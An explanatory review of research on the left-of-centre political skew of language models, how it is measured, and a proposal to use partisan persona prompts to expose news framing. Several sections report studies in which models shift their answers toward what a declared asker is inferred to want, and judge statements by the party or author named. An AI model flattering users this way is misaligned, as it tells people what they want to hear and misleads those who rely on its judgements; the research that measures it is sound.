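# Using the Political Skew of Language Models to Analyse Text

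## What does it mean to use a model's political skew as an instrument?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. When researchers ask these models political questions without assigning them a political role, most models answer somewhat left of centre. A model's political skew is its tendency to favour one side. Most research on this skew aims to measure or reduce it. A few researchers instead have a model read a news article twice, once in the role of a progressive and once in the role of a conservative, and study where the two readings differ.

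Take an invented item from a local paper:

> The city council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to raise the minimum wage for hotel and restaurant workers to $19 an hour. Dozens of workers cheered from the gallery. Maria Keller, who owns a diner on Fifth Street, said she would have to cut two of her eleven jobs. The mayor called the vote "a long overdue correction."

A model given no role might reply that the item reports a wage rise, gives room to supporters and one critic, and keeps an even tone. (These replies are invented too.) An analysis like this, without a persona, is the model's default reading. If told to read as a progressive, the same model might object that the only affected person with a name and a number is an employer, while the workers appear as a cheering crowd and their rent isn't mentioned. If told to read as a conservative, it might object that the mayor gets the last word, that the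 word "correction" presupposes that the old wage was wrong, and that the item leaves out the views of the three councillors who voted no. Each objection is about something actually in the four sentences or missing from them. None of the replies mentions that the item omits the old wage, so readers can't tell whether the rise is large.

The political readings pick out framing. The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, to promote a particular interpretation. A frame may define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the cold-war frame in American foreign news, which highlighted civil wars abroad as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended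 American support for the other side.

Omission matters as much as emphasis. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 would die under it, which is the same outcome. Entman also warns researchers not to pick out stray parts of a message and show how someone might read them against its main meaning, unless they can show that real audiences do read it that way. The warning is quite relevant to language models, because they will produce a contrary reading of any text on request.

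### How training shapes a model, and what a persona prompt changes

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers train the model on an enormous collection of text to predict how documents such as books, news articles and forum threads continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that this simple task teaches a model a lot because predicting text well requires other abilities. For example, predicting the next line of a worked multiplication takes arithmetic, and predicting the next post in a forum quarrel takes some representation of the participants' aims, beliefs and style. On this account, a pretrained model resembles an author who can write many characters, or personas.

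Post-training then develops one of those characters, the helpful "Assistant" that users meet by default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: curated conversations, rewards that reflect human ratings, and training against a written specification of good behaviour. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but it explains why a single model can give a default reading of the wage story and two partisan ones.

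Political material enters in both pretraining and post-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three openly documented models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Only about 5.4 percent of pretraining documents and 2.5 percent of post-training documents leaned left or right. Among these, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29, and the post-training collections had the largest imbalances. Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the data with the stances the models expressed on eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88, and most of the models already showed the pattern before post-training. Eight issues are few data points for a correlation, and Ceron and colleagues say that theirs does not establish that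 changing the data would change the model.

Right-leaning documents made up only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of the pretraining samples, but the full collections run to as much as four terabytes. A model that leans left by default has therefore still been trained to predict a great deal of right-leaning text.

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person or type of person. It changes which continuations are likely without retraining the model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers told Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. With no persona, or as a graduate student, it gave the correct answer, 3√3. The researchers traced part of the internal computation and found that features associated with role-playing a child strengthened the ones behind "I don't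 know", suppressing an answer the model could otherwise give.

But the same simulated preschooler also answered when asked for the square root of 25, which few real preschoolers would. This is one preliminary case, but it shows that a persona is a prediction, based on text, of how a type of person would respond. An ideological lens is a persona prompt that tells the model to interpret a text from a stated political standpoint. The "conservative" who reads the wage story is therefore the model's prediction of a conservative, and presumably it too could respond in ways that few real conservatives would.

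### Default, range and instruction

Writers often use "skew" for a model's default tendency, the range of viewpoints it can express, and the viewpoint a prompt instructs it to take. These can differ completely in the same model.

In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) measured each model's default political position and the range of positions it could take. They used the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They had 27 models write a short essay on each statement, then had one of those models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rate how far each essay agreed with the statement. In a check of 248 essays, its ratings matched the two researchers' ratings about 90 percent of the time. Essays written without an assigned persona gave the model's default position. To measure range, they assigned eight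 extreme personas, such as "Economic Left-Wing Authoritarian", and calculated how much of the compass the resulting positions enclosed.

| Model | Default, economic (− is left) | Default, social (− is libertarian) | Share of compass covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 45.1% |
| Llama 3 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3% |

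Gemini 2.0 Flash has a clearly left-libertarian default and the widest range of any model in the study. DeepSeek-R1 sits near the centre and hardly moves, whatever role it is given. The skewed model would therefore be much better than the moderate one for creating a pair of opposed readers.

A model may also not produce the viewpoint that the prompt asks for. Even under extreme personas, most of the 27 models produced little that was authoritarian, or that was economically right-wing and socially libertarian. The measure does not show whether they were unable to write such essays or had been trained not to, and it does not assess the quality of the arguments. The essays were also about political propositions, and writing them is a different task from analysing a news story. Still, the results are enough to rule out treating a model's politics as a single point. *Political Ideology Shifts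 in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats a model's political framing as an outcome of the interaction, varying with the persona and the context.

### Remove it, balance it, disclose it or use it

OpenAI wrote in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." It tested its models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, worded from several political angles, and reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on bias than their predecessors. The scoring counts one-sided emphasis and omission as well as open opinion, so its definition of bias is close to Entman's idea of a frame.

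Debiasing means changing a model's training, instructions or outputs to reduce its skew. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example, and it looks for skew by comparing a model's answers to matched requests. GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a narrower critique with many distinctions. Neither answer states a political position, and the asymmetry is visible only when the two are compared.

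Their remedy is to reward a model during training for even-handed framing and, separately, for substantive help. Both rewards are necessary because a model can earn the first by hedging about everything and the second by adopting whatever slant the request contains. The training raised the scores of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and from 51.6 to 95.1 percent on measures of symmetrical framing and helpfulness, respectively.

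Balancing is slightly different, because it requires a model to do justice to each side. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes training Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. The standard is the "Ideological Turing Test", under which people who hold a view should recognise and accept the model's description of it. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, discuss a stronger version in which every answer sets out all the reasonable viewpoints. They note that somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and that equal space can make weak claims seem more credible than they are.

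Disclosure means telling people about the skew without removing it. Fisher and colleagues argue that true neutrality is impossible, partly because the middle of the spectrum is itself a political position and partly because silence favours whichever side is already stronger. One substitute they propose is a "political nutrition label" that would break down a system's leanings by type, such as economic and social, and name likely sources, such as the training data. However, a label may not protect anyone. They cite evidence that a biased model can sway users who know about the bias.

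When a model's political skew is used as an instrument in text analysis, it is meant to expose what an article stresses and leaves out. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* tested a different use, helping people make judgements. In its randomised trials, 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of GPT-4o assistants, some of them deliberately partisan. People with partisan assistants performed better and engaged more, especially when the assistant's politics opposed their own, though they trusted it less than it deserved. Fisher and colleagues list eight ways of approximating neutrality, but using skew to analyse text is not among them. The nearest is a market of differently biased systems whose answers users could compare.

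These responses conflict less than they seem to, because removal and balance both aim mainly to change how a model responds by default. OpenAI describes its goal as objectivity "by default, with the user in control", and Anthropic lets developers who build on Claude configure it to reflect other perspectives. A company can make the default neutral and still offer a model that will read the wage story as a conservative would when asked. The responses conflict only if debiasing also narrows the range of perspectives the model can take.

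### The proposal and its difficulty

Joy Bose, an independent researcher, makes the most direct case for using the skew in *NewsLens* (May 2026). Bose notes that language models typically lean centre-left and writes that "rather than neutralising this skew, we operationalise it as an analytical instrument." The NewsLens system submits a news article to several separately prompted runs of one model. One prompt tells the model that it is "a Left-wing political analyst", another that it is "a Right-wing Conservative political analyst", and neither run receives the other's output. Bose argues that a single request for both sides tends to produce hedged prose, while separate, strongly worded roles produce committed readings that differ enough to be informative.

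That may well be true, but it is an argument for good instructions. A centre-left default might supply the progressive reading of an article, but the conservative reading has to come from the range of views the model can express when prompted. A perfectly centred model with an equally wide range should therefore work just as well. Bose could answer that "latent ideological skew" means all the partisan habits a model picks up in training, both left and right. On that generous reading, the claim is close to true by definition, and a developer could debias the default without harming the method, provided the range was not narrowed.

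The model's default lean might still affect the readings in less obvious ways. A left-leaning model might give a fluent, detailed progressive reading and a thin or caricatured conservative one, and the difference between them would then partly reflect the model and not just the article. Experiments can test this. If the default lean contributes, models that lean different ways should give different readings under the same ideological lens, and debiasing a model should shift its readings. If the readings come almost entirely from the instruction, they should be much the same whichever way the model leans. Both tests need a default reading as a baseline, to show how far each prompt moves the model. Bose reports no run of the framing task without a political role, so NewsLens leaves open whether its readings come from the model's skew or from the instruction.

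## Which way do language models lean, and how stable is the result?

To find out whether a model's skew affects how it reads text, researchers need to measure the skew. They mainly do this by giving the model political questionnaires, comparing its answers with those of people in opinion surveys, asking it to vote on real parliamentary motions, or classifying the texts it writes on political subjects. Most results fall between the centre and the moderate left. The exact position depends on the method, the country and who the model infers is asking.

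### Questionnaires and their critics

The earliest studies used questionnaires written for people. In 2023 Jochen Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Political Compass Test (a typical statement is "The freer the market, the freer the people"), and its answers placed it in the left-libertarian quadrant. Later studies got similar results with other models and other tests, such as the Political Typology quiz of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

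Critics object that these tests force a choice. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, point out that multiple-choice questions are little like what people ask chatbots. They cite work from 2024, also led by Röttger, in which models often took different positions when they could answer freely. A forced choice also hides how strongly a model favours its answer.

A second problem with the Compass is that its statements are unbalanced. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, sorted all 62 and found that agreement counts as right-wing on 36 and left-wing on only 20. The other six, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things", have no clear politics. A respondent who agreed with everything would score about 0.26 to the right on a scale from −1 to 1. Models still score well to the left, so the imbalance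 probably hides part of their skew.

### Measuring the distance from real voters

With a questionnaire, the researcher or the test's designer decides which answers count as left-wing. *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (Stanford HAI, 2023) describes how Stanford researchers avoided this by measuring how closely models' answers match public opinion. If a model answers a question much as Democrats do and unlike Republicans, it leans Democratic on that question, however anyone interprets the question.

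The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose survey respondents say whether the government should spend more, the same or less on public transport, and their answers are scored 1, 2 and 3. In this invented example, 60 percent of Democrats choose "more", 30 percent "the same" and 10 percent "less". Among Republicans, the shares are 10, 30 and 60 percent.

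A model answers "more". To turn the Democrats' answers into the model's, 30 percent of them have to move one step and 10 percent have to move two, so the distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. For the Republicans it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5. The other answers work out as follows:

| Model's answer | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The same | 0.7 | 0.7 |
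| Less | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Researchers often divide by the largest possible distance, here 2, so that scores run from 0 to 1. This measure improves on counting matches because it accounts for the order of the options, so "the same" is nearer to "more" than "less" is. The Democrats disagree among themselves, so no single answer can bring the model's distance from them below 0.5.

### When the asker declares a side

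Most audits tell the model nothing about who is asking. In April 2026 Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether that matters. They gave six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) three sets of questions: the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's typology quiz, and 1,556 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a recurring national survey.

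In the first phase, every model answered every question once with no introduction. The second phase repeated both quizzes, and the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, under six conditions that differed only in what the asker said about themselves. The two phases produced 30,990 responses.

With no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Their average Compass scores ran from −1.23 to −0.42 on a scale from −2 to 2. Of the 1,540 survey questions with data for both parties, the models were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63 percent, not far from an even split. The skew is concentrated in the questions that divide the parties, and on the 500 most partisan questions the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent.

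Then the asker declared a political side, with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," while the question and options stayed the same. The table also includes a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, in which the models had to name the answer that "the person asking this question wants to hear" before giving their own.

| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats (500 questions) | Model thinks the asker wants the Democratic answer (30 questions) |
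|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

A conservative asker moved every model to the Republican side of the midline. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest, to 14 or 15 percent. On the Compass, five of the six models crossed to the right of centre, and GPT-5 went from about −1.07 to +0.47. GPT-4o stayed on the left but moved from −1.12 to −0.50. An asker who claimed to be an academic auditing language models changed each model's share by no more than five points, so the models weren't simply reacting to being given an introduction.

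Under the conservative introduction, answers moved an average of 0.081 closer to those of Republicans, on the scale from 0 to 1. Under the progressive introduction, they moved only 0.010 closer to those of Democrats, about an eighth as far.

Törnberg and Schimmel explain this as a ceiling effect, in which the models already answer so much like Democrats that they have little room to move further left. In the transport example, a model that already answers "more" can't get any closer to the Democrats, but switching to "less" takes it a long way towards the Republicans.

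The shares in the table support this explanation. The progressive introduction had at most 30 points of room and moved the share by 10 to 17. The conservative one had at least 70 points of room and moved it by 28 to 62. The two shifts are not very different as proportions of the available room.

The factor of eight is fragile. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the leftward shift in distance from Democrats disappeared, so any ratio based on it is meaningless. The large rightward shift remained in every model, including when they removed the randomness from the models' answers.

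### Sycophancy or following instructions?

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the shifts largely to sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what it infers the user believes or wants. They argue that even an ordinary audit implies an asker. When they had the models describe the likely asker, 94 percent of 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. If the models infer that such a person wants left-leaning answers, then part of the political lean an audit measures comes from the model's inference about the auditor's politics.

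The evidence that this produces the default skew is weaker than the evidence for the shifts. On average, the models rated the imagined asker's politics at 3.9, just below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). A model that treats the Democratic answer as correct might also report that the asker wants it, on the assumption that people want correct answers. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves warn that a model's account of its reasons may not match the computation behind its answer.

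A small test points the other way. On the 30 most partisan questions, the asker was introduced as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing homework. The first two descriptions moved the models' answers about 0.03 away from Democrats' answers, and the student description made practically no difference. Describing the asker as a conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. If the models leaned left mainly to please an imagined academic, describing the asker as a retiree should have removed much of the lean. The default skew therefore seems to be a fair guide to how these models answer people who haven't declared their politics, but a bad guide to how they answer a declared conservative.

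Another possibility is that the models read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly contributes, but argue that it can't be the only explanation, because the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80 across the six). They reason that models committed to an ideology should resist an instruction to abandon it.

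That argument isn't convincing, because the same correlation would appear if all six models produced typical Republican answers on request. The models that started further left would have to move further to reach those answers. The experiment shows that a few words can reverse a model's apparent politics, but it can't clearly distinguish flattery from role-play. The difference matters for ideological lenses because a lens is an explicit instruction.

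Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the cues more carefully in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 13 models write short commentaries on 450 invented news items, each containing evidence for both sides. Some prompts described the user's political type, some included an opinion in the user's voice, and some had both or neither. A panel of three language models, including two of the 13, scored how far left or right each commentary leaned.

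Models that yielded easily to a stated opinion didn't necessarily yield to a label, and vice versa. When a prompt contained both, their combined effect was generally smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Sycophancy is therefore unlikely to be a single trait that one correction could remove from a score. The experiment also shows that the effect occurs outside multiple-choice questions.

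### Voting in three parliaments

Parliamentary motions avoid another weakness of questionnaires, that somebody has to choose the statements. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions and the parties' votes on them. They removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and told each model to vote for or against the remaining text.

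Chen and colleagues analysed the votes in two ways. They counted how often each model voted with each party, and they placed models and parties on the same map. The map used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties on an economic left–right axis and on a cultural axis from libertarian to traditional. They fitted a statistical model that predicts parties' ratings from their votes, then applied it to the language models' votes. When they left out one party at a time, the method recovered 81 to 97 percent of the variation in the ratings, though it had only 9 to 15 parties per country to learn from.

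In all three countries, the models' votes were close to those of left-wing, green and social-democratic parties and furthest from those of the right, particularly the far right. The models appear more moderate on the map. In the Netherlands they scored about 4 to 6 on the economic axis, in the middle of its 0 to 10 range. On the cultural axis they scored about 5 to 6, while the progressive parties they often voted with scored 1 to 2.

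Both results come from the same votes. One possible reason for the gap is that raw agreement depends partly on how often the model and the party each vote "for". A model that usually votes "for" will agree most with the parties that support most motions, whatever their politics.

Chen and colleagues also told the models which party had proposed a motion, without changing its text, and measured how much this changed the share of votes in favour. Naming a right-wing party tended to lower support, most consistently for GPT-4o mini, which showed the effect in all three countries. Naming a left-wing party sometimes raised support, but less predictably. A model's judgement of a proposal can therefore depend on who proposed it, which is a reason for caution when models analyse political texts with the names left in.

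Rewording the voting instruction made the smaller models change some of their votes, but the overall pattern remained. The main limitation is the age and size of the models. They include GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and several others with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about the models people use at the end of 2026.

### Open questions

In mid-2026 the Washington Post asked six more recent chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

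| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | one answer | the rest |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced of the six models, but they are balanced in different ways. Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok usually gave only one, and its left-wing and right-wing answers nearly cancelled out across questions. A single average score would put the two close together, even though a user who asks one question will get a very different kind of answer from each.

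The percentages are all consistent with a set of about 30 questions, so changing a few answers would shift them noticeably. The scoring also favours two-sided answers on every topic. The Decoder notes that Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory, and that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

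Ordinary readers had reached similar conclusions a year earlier. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports on 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models without knowing which model wrote which. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned Democratic, and they rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the consensus applied to 18 of the 30 questions, so the perceived skew still depended on the topic. Asking the models to be neutral reduced it, particularly among Republicans.

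### Writing tasks in Sweden

People often ask chatbots to write something without asking for an opinion, and *IssueBench* was the first large test built on such requests. Röttger and colleagues took 3,916 templates from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues. The eight models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, took similar positions on most issues. On a subset of 20 issues with polling data, all eight were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

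In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of each request. Six models produced 148,302 responses in Swedish. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each response on a five-point scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it. The researchers have not yet completed their planned check of these labels against human coders.

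When given neutral requests, the version of GPT behind ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only 9 and wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. The profiles of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral resembled one another. When Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, all six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. "It is not possible to say that the models support any party," Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

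Grok was the exception because of its positions on particular subjects. It scored +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), while the other five models averaged almost exactly zero. It opposed a third legal gender, which the others tended to support, and it favoured deporting dual citizens and imprisoning children more than they did.

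The comparison between Grok and the other five models is probably the study's most reliable result, because all six received identical requests. The "neutral" requests weren't entirely neutral. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already asks for a case in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing text on any proposal. The five other models supported a third legal gender on average, but they also supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act, so they evidently followed the wording of the request to some extent. This inflates support for every proposal, left or right, but it can't easily explain why Grok differs.

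The study's scoring makes the finding that most models are in the middle harder to interpret. It scores a balanced text as 0 and a party's position as 1 or 2 in either direction. A model that wrote balanced text about everything would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest positions, regardless of their direction. GPT is close to this case. "In the middle" can mean that a model holds moderate views, that it takes no side, or that its left-wing and right-wing texts cancel out.

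### Why the pictures differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro was included in both the Washington Post's American test and the Swedish test. In the American test, it gave only left-leaning arguments 70 percent of the time, ten times as often as Gemini. In the Swedish test, DeepSeek and Gemini had closely related profiles and neither showed a significant party preference, though that test used an older version of Gemini. OpenAI's models shifted even more, from the most one-sided in the American test to the most balanced in the Swedish one.

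Part of the difference comes from the task. A direct question about the death penalty calls for an answer, while a policy brief calls for a survey of arguments. Neither test included the other's task, so we can't tell how much of the difference this explains. The task also limits which tendencies a test can detect. A multiple-choice test can't record a model's tendency to present both sides, and researchers using a writing test can mistake a model's compliance with a request for a political view.

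A model's measured lean also depends on the parties it is compared with. With two parties, it has to be closer to one or the other, but with eight it could fall in several places in the middle. Bruinsma and colleagues add that Sweden is to the left of the United States on matters such as taxes and welfare, so a text that sounds Democratic to an American may sound unremarkable to a Swede.

Results from Denmark, a neighbouring country with many parties, complicate this explanation. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested popular models with a candidate questionnaire from the 2022 Danish election. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the models were centrist or left of centre, and all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties. Measuring models against many parties doesn't seem to remove a party preference by itself, and the questionnaire format may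 bring one out.

A single left-right axis is also too coarse to capture some differences between models, as Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. They measured models on several axes and found that closed commercial models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models with downloadable weights.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, compared models' support for each country's government and opposition instead of using a common left–right axis. They had nine models respond to 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. Most models supported posts from both government and opposition groups in Ukraine and opposed those from Russia's ruling party. A left–right score would not show this pattern, which would matter to anyone using a model to analyse news about the war.

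### Where the skew comes from

The leading explanation for the default skew is the leftward imbalance that Ceron and colleagues found in the training data. They measured a model's position by giving it each of 239 policy statements 2,160 times, varying the wording and the instructions, so the positions they report aren't due to one particular phrasing.

The language models used to classify the documents missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones when tested against human labels, so the true imbalance may be larger than the reported one. The positions expressed on the eight policy issues were also very similar across the pretraining collections, even though different teams had assembled them, so replacing one general collection of web text with another is unlikely to change a model's politics much.

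Post-training may add to the left-leaning skew, since its data were the most lopsided. It also commonly rewards responses that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer agreement. Törnberg and Schimmel think this reinforces sycophancy. If so, post-training may also make the skew less stable by contributing to models' readiness to abandon their left-leaning default for a conservative user.

Developers can also change a model's politics on purpose, at least on some topics. In the Washington Post's test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, in line with the public position of Elon Musk, whose company develops it. The Decoder infers that somebody intervened on that topic. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, sees more of Musk's values in Grok's texts than in other models' texts.

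Grok still gave more left-only than right-only answers overall. So did Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "Christian values and conservative principles". Half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and 3 percent contained only right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their outputs. Nobody outside the companies can confirm this, but it would explain why a developer's stated politics have changed the default lean so little.

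## Does the skew change how a model reads a text?

The tests so far record the positions a model takes when asked for them. A researcher who has a model code news articles wants to know which positions each article favours. A socialist historian can tell a conservative speech from a liberal one, and a model whose answers support a higher minimum wage can still detect that the wage story gives the mayor the last word. A left-leaning score on the Political Compass Test is therefore a reason to check whether a model misreads articles, but not evidence that it does. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, point out that critics of model bias had concentrated on conversations and surveys, although the same bias could affect text coding.

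### The name beside the statement

In 2018 the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer published an experiment in which ten people coded 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers removed the party names and then added one at random, or none, so a coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" or the same sentence beginning "We Greens". The Green name made coders more likely to choose "positive", and the name of the far-right Freedom Party made them more likely to choose "negative". The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

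Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model coded every statement without a party and under each of the four party names, ten times over. The published version, Vallejo Vera and Driggers's *LLMs as annotators* (2025), reports these changes relative to the statements without a party:

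| Party named | "Positive" labels | "Negative" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

The centre-right People's Party also pushed labels towards "negative", but this effect was smaller and was statistically significant only when the analysis adjusted for differences between statements. Telling the models to disregard the party didn't remove the bias.

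This may not be political skew. The model had to judge whether a statement favours immigration, not whether it agreed with the statement. Greens usually favour immigration, so their name is evidence about what an ambiguous sentence means, and Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that such cues can improve the labels if the model's assumptions about the parties are correct. They also tried 200 statements on less divisive subjects, where the parties' positions are less predictable, and found that changing the named party made no systematic difference. A general bias towards the left should have affected those labels too.

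The effect is still a problem for anyone who wants to know what the words themselves convey. A study of whether the Freedom Party had softened its language on immigration, for example, would tend to find that it hadn't, because the party's reputation would affect how the model labelled the new statements as well as the old ones. The names also shifted the models' labels more uniformly than the human coders' labels. Adding the Social Democrats' name to statements that GPT-4o had labelled neutral changed 18 percent of those labels to "positive" and none to "negative", whereas the human coders' changes went both ways.

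Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that models rely on party names more than people do, but the size of the gap depends on whether the calculation adjusts for individual statements. In the 2024 version, with this adjustment, the Green name raises the chance of a "positive" label by 22 points for people and 46 for the models. Without it, the models' figure is the 13.9 points in the table.

Later experiments found similar effects with other cues. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on contested subjects. With the source hidden, average agreement was above 90 percent. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models, and most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence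 at 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. DeepSeek had judged the statement by whether it fitted the supposed author rather than by the quality of the argument.

*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco et al., 2026) cites two further results. In one study, a news outlet's name shifted models' bias ratings of an otherwise unchanged article towards the outlet's known leaning. The other study was an audit that varied only the names in its texts. It found that models penalised right-wing politicians and favoured left-wing ones. The audit comes closest to showing favouritism, because the effect favoured one political side.

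In Yeste and colleagues' own experiment, simulated citizens reacted to posts by Spanish party leaders. Naming any leader lowered support for the same post, and naming Santiago Abascal, of the radical right, lowered it nearly twice as much as naming either of the others. However, the simulated citizens of the left, centre and right each ranked the leaders in the same order as their real counterparts do in polls, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily come from the model's own politics.

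### Neutral summaries and home-made articles

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) looked for skew in supposedly neutral summaries. They took 1,018 political events that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets had all covered, and asked four models to summarise the centrist article neutrally. They then used a separate model to convert the texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated how similar each summary was to the left-leaning and right-leaning articles.

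Most summaries were about equally close to the left and the right. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned right compared with the other three models, and GPT-4o mini leaned slightly left. The largest difference, between Gemini and GPT, was only 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and GPT didn't differ significantly from DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2.5. The comparison doesn't account for how close the centrist article already was to each side, so it can show how the models differ from one another but not whether any of them moved a story to the left or right.

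Zhang and colleagues also had the models label news articles as left, centre or right. Gemini mislabelled left-leaning articles most often and right-leaning ones least often. The researchers infer that Gemini is closer to the right, whose language it recognises best. The opposite inference seems just as reasonable, since a left-leaning reader might mistake left-leaning articles for neutral ones because they sound normal. Nobody can work out a model's politics from its labelling errors without knowing which inference is correct.

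The direction of the errors also varied by topic. By Zhang and colleagues' count, all four models erred to the right on elections, and all but GPT erred to the left on race. But their definition of an error is lopsided, because it counts a right-leaning article labelled "centre" as a leftward error but not a left-leaning article labelled "centre" as a rightward one.

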